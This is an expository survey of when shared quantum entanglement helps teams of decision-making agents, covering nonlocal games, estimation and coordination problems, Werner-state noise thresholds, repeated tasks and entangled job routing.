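In 2020, Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen proved that no algorithm can approximate the entangled value of every game. Their result is called MIP\* = RE. MIP\* is the class of problems whose answers a referee can check by questioning several entangled players. RE is the class of problems for which a computer search eventually confirms every "yes" answer but may run forever when the answer is "no".

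The standard example of a problem in RE is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm solves it. The 2020 proof gives a mechanical way to turn any program into a two-player game. If the program stops, the entangled value of the game is 1, and if it runs forever, the value is at most $\tfrac12$. An algorithm that could compute every entangled value to within, say, 0.2 would tell these cases apart and so solve the halting problem.

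This also limits the hierarchy of upper bounds. Searching over strategies in larger and larger dimensions gives lower bounds that converge to the entangled value. If the upper bounds always converged to the same number, running both procedures until the bounds were close enough would approximate the value of every game. Since no algorithm can do that, the upper bounds for some games must converge to a number above the entangled value. That number is the value for a broader class of strategies, in which Alice's measurements must commute with Bob's but the two need not act on separate systems. Tsirelson had asked whether the two classes lead to the same values, and the 2020 result shows that they do not.

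The difficulty is that the shared systems can be arbitrarily large. If their dimension is fixed, the problem reduces to polynomial conditions on finitely many real numbers, which algorithms can solve, though they can be extremely slow. It follows that no computable formula gives, for every game, the system size a team needs to come within 0.1 of the entangled value.

Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved around 2000 that, without entanglement, finding the best policy for a Dec-POMDP over a finite number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. This places it among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. With two possible observations and two actions, an agent that acts ten times has $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies. An algorithm can still find the best policy because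 the list is finite. If the agents may share entangled states of any size, no algorithm can approximate the value of every Dec-POMDP, even when the team acts only once, because one-step problems include all nonlocal games.

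## Tasks and states for which entanglement gives no advantage

No algorithm can compute the entangled value of every task, but short arguments show that it equals the classical value in many tasks. Some of these arguments depend on what each agent observes, and others depend on the rewards. Even in tasks where entanglement can help, a team gains nothing if its shared state is too noisy, and a state can be this noisy and still be entangled.

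### When one agent sees everything the other sees

If agent 2 observes at least everything agent 1 observes, entanglement gives no advantage, whatever the rewards, because shared randomness can reproduce every non-signalling policy $\pi$.

Agent 1's action does not depend on $o_2$, so it has a distribution $\pi_1(a_1 \mid o_1)$. Before the observations arrive, the agents use shared randomness to draw one action from this distribution for every possible $o_1$, and both keep the resulting table. Agent 1 later plays the action listed for its observation. Agent 2 knows $o_1$ too, so it can look up $a_1$ and draw its own action from the conditional distribution given $a_1$, $o_1$ and $o_2$. Together they produce

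$$\pi_1(a_1 \mid o_1)\; \pi(a_2 \mid a_1, o_1, o_2) = \pi(a_1, a_2 \mid o_1, o_2).$$

This covers every combination of observations that can occur, so some deterministic policy does as well as any non-signalling one. The earlier result for agents with only one possible observation is a special case, because the other agent knows that observation in advance. The proof also works for a longer chain of agents in which each sees everything the earlier agents see, because each can work out all the earlier actions from the table.

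Entanglement gives no advantage in a round where a one-way message delivers one agent's whole observation before the other agent must act. In the CHSH game, for example, a single bit sent this way lets the players win every time. If the message carries only part of the observation, entanglement may still give an advantage.

### Estimating a hidden bit

In the estimation problem of Deshpande and Kulkarni, neither agent sees everything the other sees. The team's estimate of the hidden bit is the XOR of their actions. A correct estimate earns 1 if the bit is 0 and $\chi$ if it is 1. In the best deterministic policy, at most one agent uses its observation, and the expected reward is

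$$\tfrac12 \max\{1,\; \chi,\; \lambda(1+\chi)\},$$

where $\lambda$ is the accuracy of the better observer.

To find out when entanglement improves on this, let

$$c_{xy} = P(x,y,0) - \chi\, P(x,y,1),$$

where the last argument of $P$ is the hidden bit. This is positive if matching is better for observations $x$ and $y$, and negative if differing is better. The expected reward is a constant plus $\tfrac12\sum c_{xy}E_{xy}$, so the problem is an XOR game with unequal stakes.

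If the product of the four numbers $c_{xy}$ is positive or zero, a fixed rule can make the best choice for every pair of observations, and no strategy can improve on it. If the product is negative, every fixed rule gets at least one pair wrong, as in the CHSH game. The best fixed rule is wrong only on the pair with the smallest $|c_{xy}|$. Let $m_4$ be that smallest value, and $m_1, m_2, m_3$ the values of $|c_{xy}|$ for the other pairs.

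Entangled strategies replace the rule's signs with unit vectors. After we absorb the signs of the best rule into the vectors, the three pairs that it gets right link the four vectors in a chain. Call the steps along this chain $e_1, e_2, e_3$. The inner product of two unit vectors is 1 minus half their squared distance, so $\sum c_{xy}E_{xy}$ equals

$$m_1+m_2+m_3-m_4 \;-\; \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^3 m_i|e_i|^2 \;+\; \tfrac12 m_4\,|e_1+e_2+e_3|^2.$$

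The first four terms are the classical optimum. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $|e_1+e_2+e_3|^2$ is at most $(1/m_1+1/m_2+1/m_3)$ times $\sum m_i|e_i|^2$, and short steps in nearly the same direction can come as close to this limit as one likes. Entanglement therefore helps exactly when

$$\frac1{m_4} < \frac1{m_1}+\frac1{m_2}+\frac1{m_3}.$$

(Ding and Jiang's limits of 0.293 and 0.707 for the trading servers follow from the same condition.)

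With $\chi = 3$ and two equally accurate observers, the values are:

| Accuracy of each agent | Shared randomness | Entanglement | Non-signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 0.65 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.528 |
| 0.70 | 1.500 | 1.503 | 1.610 |
| 0.75 | 1.500 | 1.555 | 1.688 |
| 0.80 | 1.600 | 1.631 | 1.760 |
| 0.90 | 1.800 | 1.807 | 1.890 |
| 1.00 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

When the observations' accuracy is below 0.634, even someone who saw both would always estimate 1, because the larger reward outweighs the evidence. The quantum advantage starts at an accuracy of 0.689 and lasts until the observations are perfect. It peaks at about 3.6% when the accuracy is 0.75, where the best deterministic policy switches from ignoring both observations to using one.

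Entanglement helps over a much narrower range of accuracies when the agents' accuracies differ. If one agent has an accuracy of 0.65, entanglement helps only if the other's is between about 0.718 and 0.775, and at 0.75 the gain is about 1%. Non-signalling policies keep an advantage up to 0.848. Above that, the best estimate is the better agent's observation. For $\chi \ge 1$, this happens once the better agent's odds of being right exceed $\chi$ times the other's.

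The advantage also depends on the weight $\chi$. Deshpande and Kulkarni found numerically that, for two agents with accuracy 0.8, entanglement helps only within a certain range of $\chi$, and not at $\chi = 1$. By the condition above, this range runs from about 0.16 to 6.34. For non-signalling policies, the range is $\tfrac1{16}$ to 16. At $\chi = 1$, conflicting observations cancel out, so the team's estimate does not matter when they conflict. One agent can then play its observation while the other plays 0, which is right whenever the choice matters. If $\chi$ is very large or very small, the team should always give the estimate with the larger reward. The gain is greatest, at about 3.4%, when $\chi = 4$ and, by symmetry, when $\chi = \tfrac14$.

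### The coordination dilemma

Deshpande and Kulkarni use the term "coordination dilemma" for a problem in which two agents should match their actions in one state and mismatch them in the other, but neither knows for certain what the state is or what the other has observed. To test whether entanglement helps only in such dilemmas, they classified a family of two-agent tasks in which the hidden state, each observation and each action take two values. In each state, a set of joint actions earns a reward, which is 1 in state 0 and $\chi$ in state 1, and the rest earn nothing. There are 16 possible sets for each state, which makes 256 classes.

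A class admits a quantum advantage if entanglement helps for at least one value of $\chi$ and one joint distribution of the state and observations. Whether a class admits an advantage does not change if we swap the agents, relabel either agent's actions or swap the two states. Only ten classes admit an advantage, and these symmetries reduce them to two types.

| Joint actions that earn a reward | Classes | Advantage possible |
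|---|---|---|
| None in at least one state | 31 | No |
| At least one that pays in both states | 175 | No |
| One in each state, not the same one | 12 | No |
| One in one state; in the other, the two in which a particular agent takes a particular action | 16 | No |
| In each state, the two in which the same agent takes a particular action | 4 | No |
| One in one state, the remaining three in the other | 8 | No |
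| One in one state; in the other, the two that change exactly one agent's action | 8 | Yes |
| Matching actions in one state, mismatching actions in the other | 2 | Yes |

If some joint action earns a reward in both states, the agents can always play it. If no joint action earns a reward in one of the states, they can always play one that does in the other. In several other classes of task, one agent has an action that is never worse than its alternative, so it can always play that action. The other agent then faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem.

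That leaves two kinds of task without an advantage. For these, it is enough to check the eight versions of the PR box, because the other corners of the non-signalling polytope are deterministic policies. Suppose first that both agents must play 0 in state 0 and both must play 1 in state 1. A PR box produces each of these joint actions with probability at most $\tfrac12$, whatever the observations. It therefore scores no higher than the average of the scores for "always play 0" and "always play 1", so the better of those two rules does at least as well.

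The other kind arises when the team's estimate is the OR of its actions, so that it is 0 only if both agents play 0. The expected reward then depends only on the probability that both play 0 for each pair of observations. Some PR boxes make the actions match on three pairs and differ on the fourth, which gives probabilities of $\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0$. An equal mixture of two fixed rules gives the same numbers. Under one rule, both agents play 0 on two of the three pairs that share an observation, and under the other they do so only on the remaining pair. The other PR boxes make the actions match on a single pair, and an equal mixture of "both play 0 on that pair only" and "never both play 0" reproduces those probabilities. No non-signalling policy can therefore beat the best fixed rule. (Deshpande and Kulkarni checked the eight cases with a computer program.)

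With an OR estimate, an agent who is confident that the state is 1 can guarantee an estimate of 1 by playing 1. Neither agent can guarantee the result of an XOR estimate alone, because the other's action can always reverse it.

In the eight classes with a partial dilemma, the agents are rewarded when both play 0 in state 0 or when their actions differ in state 1, so they are never rewarded for both playing 1. Deshpande and Kulkarni give an example in which the state is 0 exactly when both agents observe 1, which has probability 0.4. The other three pairs of observations have probability 0.2 each. With $\chi = 2$, each of the four pairs contributes up to 0.4 to the expected reward. A fixed rule can be right on at most three pairs, so its expected reward is at most 1.2.

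Agents who share a Bell state can do slightly better. Let the first measure at 0° when it observes 0 and 30° when it observes 1, and let the second measure at 105° and 75°. On each of the three pairs where they should differ, they do so with probability $\cos^2 15° \approx 0.933$. On the fourth pair, both play 0 with probability $\tfrac14$. The expected reward is

$$0.4 \times (3 \times 0.933 + 0.25) \approx 1.22.$$

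(Deshpande and Kulkarni reach the same figure with a less entangled state, although the measurements they print would earn only 1.18 because of an error in the phases.)

Under the OR rule, the team in the same example can earn the maximum of 1.6 without sharing anything. An agent who observes 0 knows that the state is 1 and plays 1, while an agent who observes 1 plays 0.

### How far the binary result generalises

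A task in one of the ten classes may still give no advantage, because of the limits on accuracy and weight. The 256 classes also do not cover every binary task, because in each class all the rewarded joint actions in a given state earn the same amount. In the last example, suppose that both agents playing 1 in state 1 earned a fraction of the full reward. The task is a partial dilemma if the fraction is 0 and the OR rule if it is 1. The measurements above still beat every fixed rule as long as the fraction is below about 5%.

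If one joint action is best in every state, entanglement gives no advantage, however many agents, observations and actions there are. But the idea of matching in one state and mismatching in another does not carry over directly to larger tasks. In the magic square game, the players' numbers must always match, and the cell in which they must match changes.

*Quantum Advantage for Coordinated Frequency Selection Against Distributed Jammers* (2026) also covers larger sets of actions. Separated parties choose among $n$ frequency bands, only some of which are safe. When two bands are safe, one Bell pair gives an advantage for every $n$, and the advantage approaches 5.4% as $n$ grows.

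The required size of the quantum systems also differs. Deshpande and Kulkarni prove that one qubit per agent is enough when each agent has two observations and two actions. Each agent then has only two projective measurements, each with two outcomes. By Jordan's lemma, a suitable basis splits the matrices of both measurements into blocks of size at most two. The agent can first measure which block its system is in without changing the outcome probabilities of either measurement, which leaves at most a qubit. The joint policy is therefore a mixture of two-qubit policies and cannot achieve a higher reward than the best of them. With three observations each, one qubit per agent is no longer always enough, because larger systems can violate the additional Bell inequality that appears in that case by slightly more.

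### Pure states always help in some task

A team may also fail to gain because of the state it shares. For pure states, this happens only if the state is not entangled at all, as Nicolas Gisin proved in 1991 for two agents. With a suitable choice of basis for each agent, every pure state of two qubits has the form

$$\cos\theta\,|00\rangle + \sin\theta\,|11\rangle,$$

which is entangled unless $\sin2\theta = 0$. In the CHSH game, let Alice measure $Z$ on question 0 and $X$ on question 1, and let Bob measure $\cos\beta\, Z + \sin\beta\, X$ or $\cos\beta\, Z - \sin\beta\, X$. Two $Z$ outcomes always agree, two $X$ outcomes have correlation $\sin2\theta$, and an $X$ outcome is uncorrelated with a $Z$ outcome. The CHSH expression is therefore

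$$S = 2\cos\beta + 2\sin2\theta\,\sin\beta,$$

and the best choice of $\beta$ gives $S = 2\sqrt{1+\sin^2 2\theta}$. This exceeds 2 for every entangled state, though only slightly when the entanglement is weak. Later proofs cover larger systems and more than two agents.

### Werner states and the effect of noise

Real states are never perfectly pure. A standard model of noise is the Werner state, named after the physicist Reinhard Werner,

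$$\rho_v = v\,\rho_{\text{Bell}} + (1-v)\,\tfrac{I}{4},$$

where the number $v$ between 0 and 1 is the visibility. With probability $1-v$, the agents in effect hold two unrelated random bits instead of a Bell state. (Werner used a different Bell state, which changes only the labels of one agent's measurements.)

The Werner state with visibility $v$ is entangled exactly when $v > \tfrac13$. In a joint test of both qubits for the Bell state, a product state passes with probability at most $\tfrac12$, so the same limit holds for every separable state. The Werner state passes with probability $(1+3v)/4$, which is greater than $\tfrac12$ when $v > \tfrac13$. At $v = \tfrac13$, it is an equal mixture of six product states, in which the qubits have equal values of $X$, equal values of $Z$ or opposite values of $Y$. At lower visibilities, it is a mixture of these six states and noise.

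An advantage in the CHSH game requires much more than this. Noise multiplies every correlation by the visibility $v$, so the best value of $S$ is $2\sqrt2\,v$, which exceeds 2 only if $v > 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$. Tasks with smaller gains are more sensitive to noise. In the estimation problem with accuracy 0.8 and $\chi = 3$, the Bell state raises the expected reward from 1.6 to 1.631, but a Werner state helps only if its visibility exceeds about 0.951. A team with a visibility of 0.9 would therefore have an advantage in the CHSH game but not in this estimation problem.

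### Werner's model

In 1989, Werner showed that some entangled Werner states that give no advantage in the CHSH game give none in any other task either, at least when the agents make only projective measurements. He gave a local model, which is a way to reproduce the results of all such measurements with shared randomness alone.

A two-outcome projective measurement on a qubit corresponds to a direction in space, with the unit vector $u = (u_x, u_y, u_z)$ representing the measurement $u_xX + u_yY + u_zZ$. If Alice and Bob share a Werner state and measure along $u$ and $w$ respectively (with the sign of Bob's $y$ coordinate reversed), each gets either outcome with probability 1/2, and the correlation between their outcomes is $v\,u\cdot w$.

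In the model, Alice and Bob share a direction $\lambda$, drawn uniformly from the sphere. Alice answers $+1$ if $u\cdot\lambda$ is positive and $-1$ otherwise. Bob answers $+1$ with probability $(1 + w\cdot\lambda)/2$, as he would if his qubit really were in a pure state pointing along $\lambda$. For a given $\lambda$, his average answer is $w\cdot\lambda$, so the correlation is the average of $\mathrm{sign}(u\cdot\lambda)\,(w\cdot\lambda)$. The parts of $\lambda$ perpendicular to $u$ cancel, and the part along $u$ has an average absolute value of $\tfrac12$. The result is

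$$\tfrac12\, u\cdot w,$$

which is the correlation of a Werner state with $v = \tfrac12$. For lower visibilities, Alice can replace some of her answers with coin flips. Werner states with visibilities between $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac12$ are therefore entangled, yet a team that makes one projective measurement per agent on such a state could use shared random numbers instead.

### Barrett's extension to POVMs

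The model does not cover general POVMs, so agents might still have gained an advantage by using them. In 2002, Jonathan Barrett constructed a model that covers them for $v \le \tfrac{5}{12}$. It is enough to consider POVMs whose matrices have rank one, since agents can produce the others by merging outcomes. Each matrix is then $x_i$ times the projection along a direction $u_i$, where the weights $x_i$ sum to 2 and the vectors $x_iu_i$ sum to zero.

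The agents again share a random direction $\lambda$. Bob answers as if his qubit pointed along $\lambda$. Alice first assigns probability $x_i(1+u_i\cdot\lambda)/2$ to each answer $i$ with $u_i\cdot\lambda > 0$, which is the probability of that answer if her qubit also pointed along $\lambda$. She then distributes the remaining probability over all answers in proportion to $x_i$.

The remainder does not contribute to the correlation, because it depends on $i$ only through $x_i$ and the vectors $x_iu_i$ sum to zero when we average over $\lambda$. For the rest, write $t = u_i\cdot\lambda$, which is uniform between $-1$ and 1. The coefficient of the correlation is

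$$\int_0^1 t\,(1+t)\,\tfrac{dt}{2} = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac13\right) = \tfrac{5}{12}.$$

In 2023, Zhang and Chitambar, and independently Renner, raised the limit for POVMs to $v = \tfrac12$.

### The threshold for projective measurements

For projective measurements, the threshold has an exact expression. Each agent's own outcome is a fair coin flip, so a local model only has to reproduce the correlations $v\,u\cdot w$. The threshold depends on $K_G(3)$, the version of Grothendieck's constant for vectors in three dimensions. *Grothendieck's constant and local models for noisy entangled quantum states* proves that a local model exists if and only if

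$$v \le \frac{1}{K_G(3)}.$$

This constant lies between 1.4387 and 1.4546, so the threshold lies between 0.687 and 0.695. The upper bound on the constant comes from a 2023 paper by Designolle and colleagues.

| Visibility | What is known |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | Not entangled |
| Above 1/3, up to 1/2 | Entangled, but shared randomness reproduces all POVMs |
| Above 1/2, up to about 0.687 | Shared randomness reproduces all projective measurements; the answer for POVMs is open |
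| About 0.687 to 0.695 | Open |
| About 0.695 to 0.707 | Helps in some task, but not in the CHSH game |
| Above 0.707 | Helps in the CHSH game |

Agents can gain from a Werner state with visibility just below 0.707 only if each agent uses measurement directions that do not all lie in one plane. The same paper shows that if Alice's directions all lie in one plane, a local model exists for every visibility up to $1/\sqrt2$. The first known violation below $1/\sqrt2$, which Tamás Vértesi published in 2008, used 465 measurements per agent and worked only down to a visibility of 0.7056. Every visibility above the threshold allows a violation, as *Better local hidden variable models for two-qubit Werner states* (2016) points out, but the number of measurements needed may grow without limit close to the threshold.

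*Local hidden-variable models for entangled quantum states* (2014) applies the same method to other states mixed with noise. If the original state makes up at most $1/K_G$ (about 0.56) of the mixture, shared randomness reproduces the correlations between two-outcome measurements in any dimension. This assumes that both outcomes of each measurement would be equally likely on the noise alone, and it does not cover the probabilities of each agent's individual outcomes.

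### Many copies of a useless state

All these models describe a single pair of qubits, with each agent measuring its own qubit once. Every entangled Werner state can help in some task if the team shares many pairs in that state and each agent measures all its qubits together. Carlos Palazuelos showed this effect for certain states in 2012, and Daniel Cavalcanti and colleagues extended the result in 2013.

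The proof uses the Khot-Vishnoi game. A Werner state is a mixture of the four Bell states, in which the desired one has weight $F = (1+3v)/4$. With $k$ pairs, all of them are in the desired state with probability $F^k$, and the team then holds a maximally entangled state of dimension $N = 2^k$. It therefore wins with probability at least

$$F^k \cdot \frac{4}{(\ln N)^2},$$

while players with only shared randomness win with probability of order $1/N = 2^{-k}$. The ratio grows like $(2F)^k/k^2$, which eventually exceeds any limit if $F > \tfrac12$. This is the same condition as $v > \tfrac13$.

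An advantage requires only a moderate number of pairs but an enormous game. At $v = \tfrac12$, where a single pair gives no advantage under any measurement, these bounds prove an advantage with 41 pairs, in a game where each player has more than $2^{2^{40}}$ possible questions.

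## Repeated and sequential tasks

Most of the tasks so far last a single round. When a team acts repeatedly, an agent can use its past observations to infer something about what its partners are observing now, and the more it can infer, the less it needs entanglement. Its actions can also change the state of the environment or what the other agents will see. Entanglement also runs out, because a projective measurement on one half of a Bell pair leaves the pair in a product state.

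### An advantage that lasts

Anantharam turned the magic square game into a task that never ends. At each time $n$, the state consists of a row $X_n$, which only Alice sees, and a column $Y_n$, which only Bob sees. Each fills in three numbers under the rules of the game, and the reward is the product of the two numbers in the common cell, which is $+1$ if they match and $-1$ if they don't. The next row and column may depend on the current ones and on the agents' actions, but whatever has happened, each of the nine combinations comes next with probability greater than $\delta$, a fixed number between 0 and $\tfrac19$. The team aims to maximise its long-run average reward.

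With two fresh Bell pairs per step, the agents can use the perfect magic-square strategy every time and earn an average of 1. Without entanglement, their long-run average is at most $1 - 2\delta$, however much randomness they share.

This bound has to hold however Alice and Bob use their histories. Anantharam proves it for an easier task, in which both agents see all previous rows and columns before each step. They can ignore this information, so it cannot lower their best average, and a bound for the easier task also holds for the original one.

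Let $Z_n$ stand for all past rows and columns together with the shared random numbers. Both agents now know $Z_n$, and the only thing each lacks is the other's current observation. For a given $Z_n$, Alice has a fixed rule that assigns three numbers to each row, and Bob has one that assigns three numbers to each column. By the parity argument for the magic square, two such rules disagree in at least one cell. That cell comes up with probability greater than $\delta$, so

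$$\mathbb{E}[r_n \mid Z_n] \le (1-\delta)\cdot 1 + \delta\cdot(-1) = 1 - 2\delta.$$

Averaging over $Z_n$ and over time gives the result. (The initial state need not satisfy the condition on $\delta$, but a single step does not affect a long-run average.)

If all nine combinations are equally likely at every step, the bound is $\tfrac79$, as in a single round. If $\delta$ is tiny, the guaranteed advantage is tiny too, although the true one may be larger. The proof also shows that the advantage would remain even if, after each step, the agents could tell each other everything they had seen, because each step brings new uncertainty that knowing the past doesn't remove. For the same reason, the single-round advantage also lasts in a CHSH game with independent questions in every round.

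### An advantage that disappears

In Anantharam's second example, the rules and rewards are the same, but the state moves through a fixed cycle of (row, column) pairs:

$$(1,1)\to(1,2)\to(2,3)\to(2,2)\to(3,3)\to(3,1)\to(1,3)\to(2,1)\to(3,2)\to(1,1).$$

If the starting point is uniformly random and the agents act only once, this is the ordinary magic square game, and entanglement raises the best expected reward from $\tfrac79$ to 1. If they keep acting, the best long-run average reward is the same with or without entanglement.

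Over one cycle, Alice sees the rows 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 1, 2, 3, and Bob sees the columns 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 1, 2. No sequence of three consecutive entries occurs twice in either list, even counting those that wrap from the end to the beginning. After three observations, each agent therefore knows the exact state, including what the other is observing. From then on, both can put $+1$ in the common cell and choose their other numbers to satisfy the rules.

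Two observations are enough for a perfect reward. Alice can always play $+,+,+$. The last two columns Bob has seen leave at most two possible rows, so he can put his $-1$ in a row he has ruled out. For example, if he has seen column 1 and then column 2, the state is $(1,2)$ or $(3,2)$, and he puts the $-1$ in row 2.

Entanglement thus helps only in the first step, where it raises the reward by $\tfrac29$. This gain doesn't affect the long-run average, but it does increase the discounted sum. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the team's discounted total is 10 with entanglement and about 9.78 without it.

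### When one agent's action changes what the other sees

*Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures* (Baruah, Teli and Kulkarni, 2026) studies a version of the CHSH game in which the first agent's action affects the second agent's observation. The first agent observes a bit $y_1$ and chooses a bit $u_1$. A noisy channel carries $y_1 \oplus u_1$ to the second agent, flipping it with probability $\varepsilon$. The second agent observes the result, $y_2$, and chooses $u_2$. The agents win if $u_1 \oplus u_2 = y_1 \wedge y_2$. The first agent's choice therefore appears in the winning condition and also affects what the second agent observes, which control theorists call the dual effect.

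Suppose $y_1$ is a fair coin flip and $\varepsilon$ is at most one half. Without entanglement, the first agent can always play 0 while the second repeats the bit it receives. They then lose only if $y_1$ is 0 and the channel flips it, which happens with probability $\varepsilon/2$. No other classical strategy does better.

Agents who make projective measurements on a Bell pair lose at least 14.6% of the time, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. The first agent's outcome is a fair coin flip that is independent of $y_1$, so the signal $y_1 \oplus u_1$ is also random, and the second agent learns nothing about $y_1$ from it, even over a perfect channel. According to the formulas of Baruah and colleagues, entanglement helps in this case only if $\varepsilon$ is between about 0.293 and 0.707.

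At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, the classical strategy wins 90% of the time and the best projective measurements win 85.4%. In an ordinary CHSH game where the second question is 1 with probability 0.2, the classical value is also 90%, but entangled players can win 91.2%. The chance to signal removes the advantage because the measurement scrambles the signal. Baruah and colleagues allow every POVM, but only with one Bell pair as the shared state. Their result does not cover less entangled states, which would let the first agent's outcome depend more on $y_1$.

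### Two routers over time

The routing problem of Ferreira da Silva and Wehner is a less artificial sequential task. Customers arrive in pairs, one at each router, at random moments with an average rate $\lambda$. Job lengths are independent and exponentially distributed, and we measure time in units of their mean. Each server handles its customers in order of arrival. An uninterrupted stretch of length $t$ on the background task produces an output $T(t)$, which grows more than proportionally with $t$.

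The routers affect the background output only through $p$, the fraction of pairs they split. The servers are free for a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the time whatever the routers do. A server receives work from every split pair and from half of the others, so new work arrives at rate $\lambda(1+p)/2$. More splitting therefore divides the same total free time into shorter, less productive stretches.

The customers' waiting time also depends on which pairs the routers split. For jobs of length $x_1$ and $x_2$, the benefit of splitting is

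$$w(x_1,x_2) = \frac{\lambda}{2(1-\lambda)}\,x_1x_2 + \frac{x_1+x_2}{4}.$$

The product comes from the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula in queueing theory. In this formula, the mean wait increases with the mean square of the work that arrives at once. Two jobs contribute $(x_1+x_2)^2$ if they go to the same server and $x_1^2+x_2^2$ if they go to different servers, a difference of $2x_1x_2$. The other term is the average time a customer would wait for the other member of the pair.

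The mean wait is a constant minus the average of $w$ over all pairs, counting unsplit pairs as 0. With $\lambda = 0.8$, two jobs of length 2 have $w = 9$, while a job of length 4 and one of negligible length have $w = 1$. (In a 2025 workshop version, Ferreira da Silva and Wehner based the ideal rule on the sum $x_1+x_2$ alone, which would treat these two pairs alike. They counted all wrong decisions equally and found that routers match that rule 81.5% of the time with entanglement and 76.2% without it, but could not prove that the classical figure was the best possible.)

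To turn this into a game, let each router's output $o_A$ or $o_B$ be $+1$ for one server and $-1$ for the other. The payoff is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[o_A(x_1)\,o_B(x_2)\,w(x_1,x_2)\big],$$

and the routers must split a fixed fraction $p$ of pairs. Each unit of payoff reduces the mean wait by half a unit. At equal $p$ the background output is equal too, so a higher payoff means a shorter wait at no cost to the background task.

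### The best classical routers

A deterministic rule could assign the two servers to job lengths in any pattern, so there are infinitely many possible rules. Ferreira da Silva and Wehner prove that it is enough to search among threshold rules. With Bob's rule fixed and the payoff averaged over his job, a job of length $x_1$ at Alice's router contributes $-o_A(x_1)$ times a linear function of $x_1$, because $w$ is linear in $x_1$. The required $p$ fixes Alice's average output, and a Lagrange multiplier for this condition only adds a constant to the linear function. Alice's best output therefore depends on the sign of a linear function, which changes at most once as $x_1$ increases. She should use one server for jobs below some length and the other for longer jobs, and the same argument applies to Bob.

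This leaves two thresholds. The paper checks 500 values of one, uses the condition on $p$ to determine the other, and bounds how far the payoff could rise between the checked values. Because $p$ is an average, shared randomness can also help by mixing rules that split different fractions of pairs, so the paper takes the smallest concave function of $p$ that lies on or above the best deterministic payoffs.

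For $\lambda = 0.8$ and $p = 0.2$, the formulas lead to a very lopsided rule. One router always chooses the left-hand server, and the other chooses the right-hand server only for jobs longer than about 1.61. A shared coin that swaps left and right for both routers keeps the servers equally busy. (The paper places the best thresholds away from this extreme, but at $p = 0.2$ its own payoff formula is highest there. The benchmark hardly changes, because the grid extends almost to the extreme.)

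### The size of the gain

Entangled routers share one Bell pair for each pair of customers. Each router measures its half of the Bell pair at an angle that varies smoothly with the length of its job. Ferreira da Silva and Wehner use quadratic functions with numerically optimised coefficients to set the angles. At $\lambda = 0.8$, these strategies beat the classical bound for every $p$ from 0.075 to 0.325. The largest gain is near $p = 0.2$, where they reduce the mean wait by about 0.073 mean job lengths.

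The paper describes this as a 21% cut in the waiting-time gap, which is the extra wait compared with routers that both see both jobs. The following table shows that the gap itself is small. Each server's productivity on the background task is assumed to climb towards its maximum as $1 - e^{-t/2}$, and the table gives the output as a share of what a server without this warm-up would produce in its free time.

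| Routing rule | Pairs split | Mean wait | Background output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never split, random server | 0% | 6.50 | 56% |
| Best with shared randomness | 20% | 5.28 | 51% |
| Entangled strategy | 20% | 5.20 | 51% |
| Both routers see both jobs | 20% | 4.9 | 51% |
| Always split | 100% | 4.00 | 38% |

Entanglement shortens the mean wait by about 1.4%. Alternatively, at the same wait, entangled routers need to split only about 18.1% of pairs instead of 20%, and background output rises by about 0.8%.

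Ferreira da Silva and Wehner argue that a small improvement in coordination can have a large effect when long uninterrupted stretches are especially valuable, but the effect in their warm-up example is below 1%. If output grows as $t^k$, a formula in their workshop version gives a gain factor of about $1.016^{k-1}$ for the same two splitting rates, which is a 6.6% gain for $k = 5$. A large gain therefore requires a background task whose output falls extremely sharply when it is interrupted.

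### Independent and bursty arrivals

Customers rarely arrive at two routers at the same instant. When they arrive independently, the routers also have to agree on which Bell pair to measure. In their simulations, Ferreira da Silva and Wehner let customers wait in a buffer at each router until a common clock ticks. At every tick, both routers measure the next Bell pair, and a router with an empty buffer discards its outcome. A slow clock makes customers wait longer, but with a fast clock, often only one router has a customer at a given tick, so there is nothing to coordinate.

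The simulations covered 30 combinations of clock speed and splitting rate. The largest reduction in waiting time rose from about 5% at $\lambda = 0.5$ to about 14% at $\lambda = 0.99$, and the average reduction rose from about 3% to 7%. Other simulations used bursty traffic, in which customers arrive at twice the usual rate for a while and then not at all. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the largest reduction was about 18% with long bursts, compared with 10% for ordinary random arrivals. The measurement angles were the ones for the original model, so different angles might give larger reductions.

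But the classical routers in these simulations had to wait for the same clock, even though classical routers can decide as soon as a customer arrives. The paper acknowledges this and uses the clock to compare both teams on the same terms. The added delay can be considerable. If the ticks come at random, a customer spends on average $1/(\nu-\lambda)$ in the buffer, where $\nu$ is the clock rate. At $\lambda = 0.9$, this is about 5.6 mean job lengths for the slowest clock in the simulations and 0.28 for the fastest. The simulations therefore do not show whether entangled routers would beat classical ones that choose their own timing.

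### What the routers are not allowed to use

Even in the original model, the classical routers face a restriction unrelated to communication. Each may use only the length of its current job, with no memory of what came before. Because customers arrive in pairs, routers with memory could both count the pairs without communicating.

Suppose the routers ignore job lengths and send the first pair of jobs to the left-hand server, the second to the right-hand one, and so on. Each server then receives work at more regular intervals. With the table's parameters, the mean wait falls from 6.50 to 4.23, and the background output is 46%. For the same output, the mean wait is about 4.52 under the best classical rule without memory, and still about 4.3 when routers without memory see both jobs.

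Taking turns therefore gains about four times as much in this example as entanglement does at best. The example does not refute the advantage that Ferreira da Silva and Wehner certify, because its background output is below the range they cover and because entangled routers could take turns too. But their benchmark is not the best that classical routers can do without communicating, and it is unknown how much entanglement adds when both classical and entangled routers use their histories.

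A router could also estimate the queues from its record of where it sent earlier jobs, and delayed messages would improve the estimate. When the mean wait is about five job lengths, a queue report one job length old is still useful. The paper excludes such messages and leaves the comparison to future work. By contrast, complete reports on the past do not remove the advantage of entanglement in the magic-square task.

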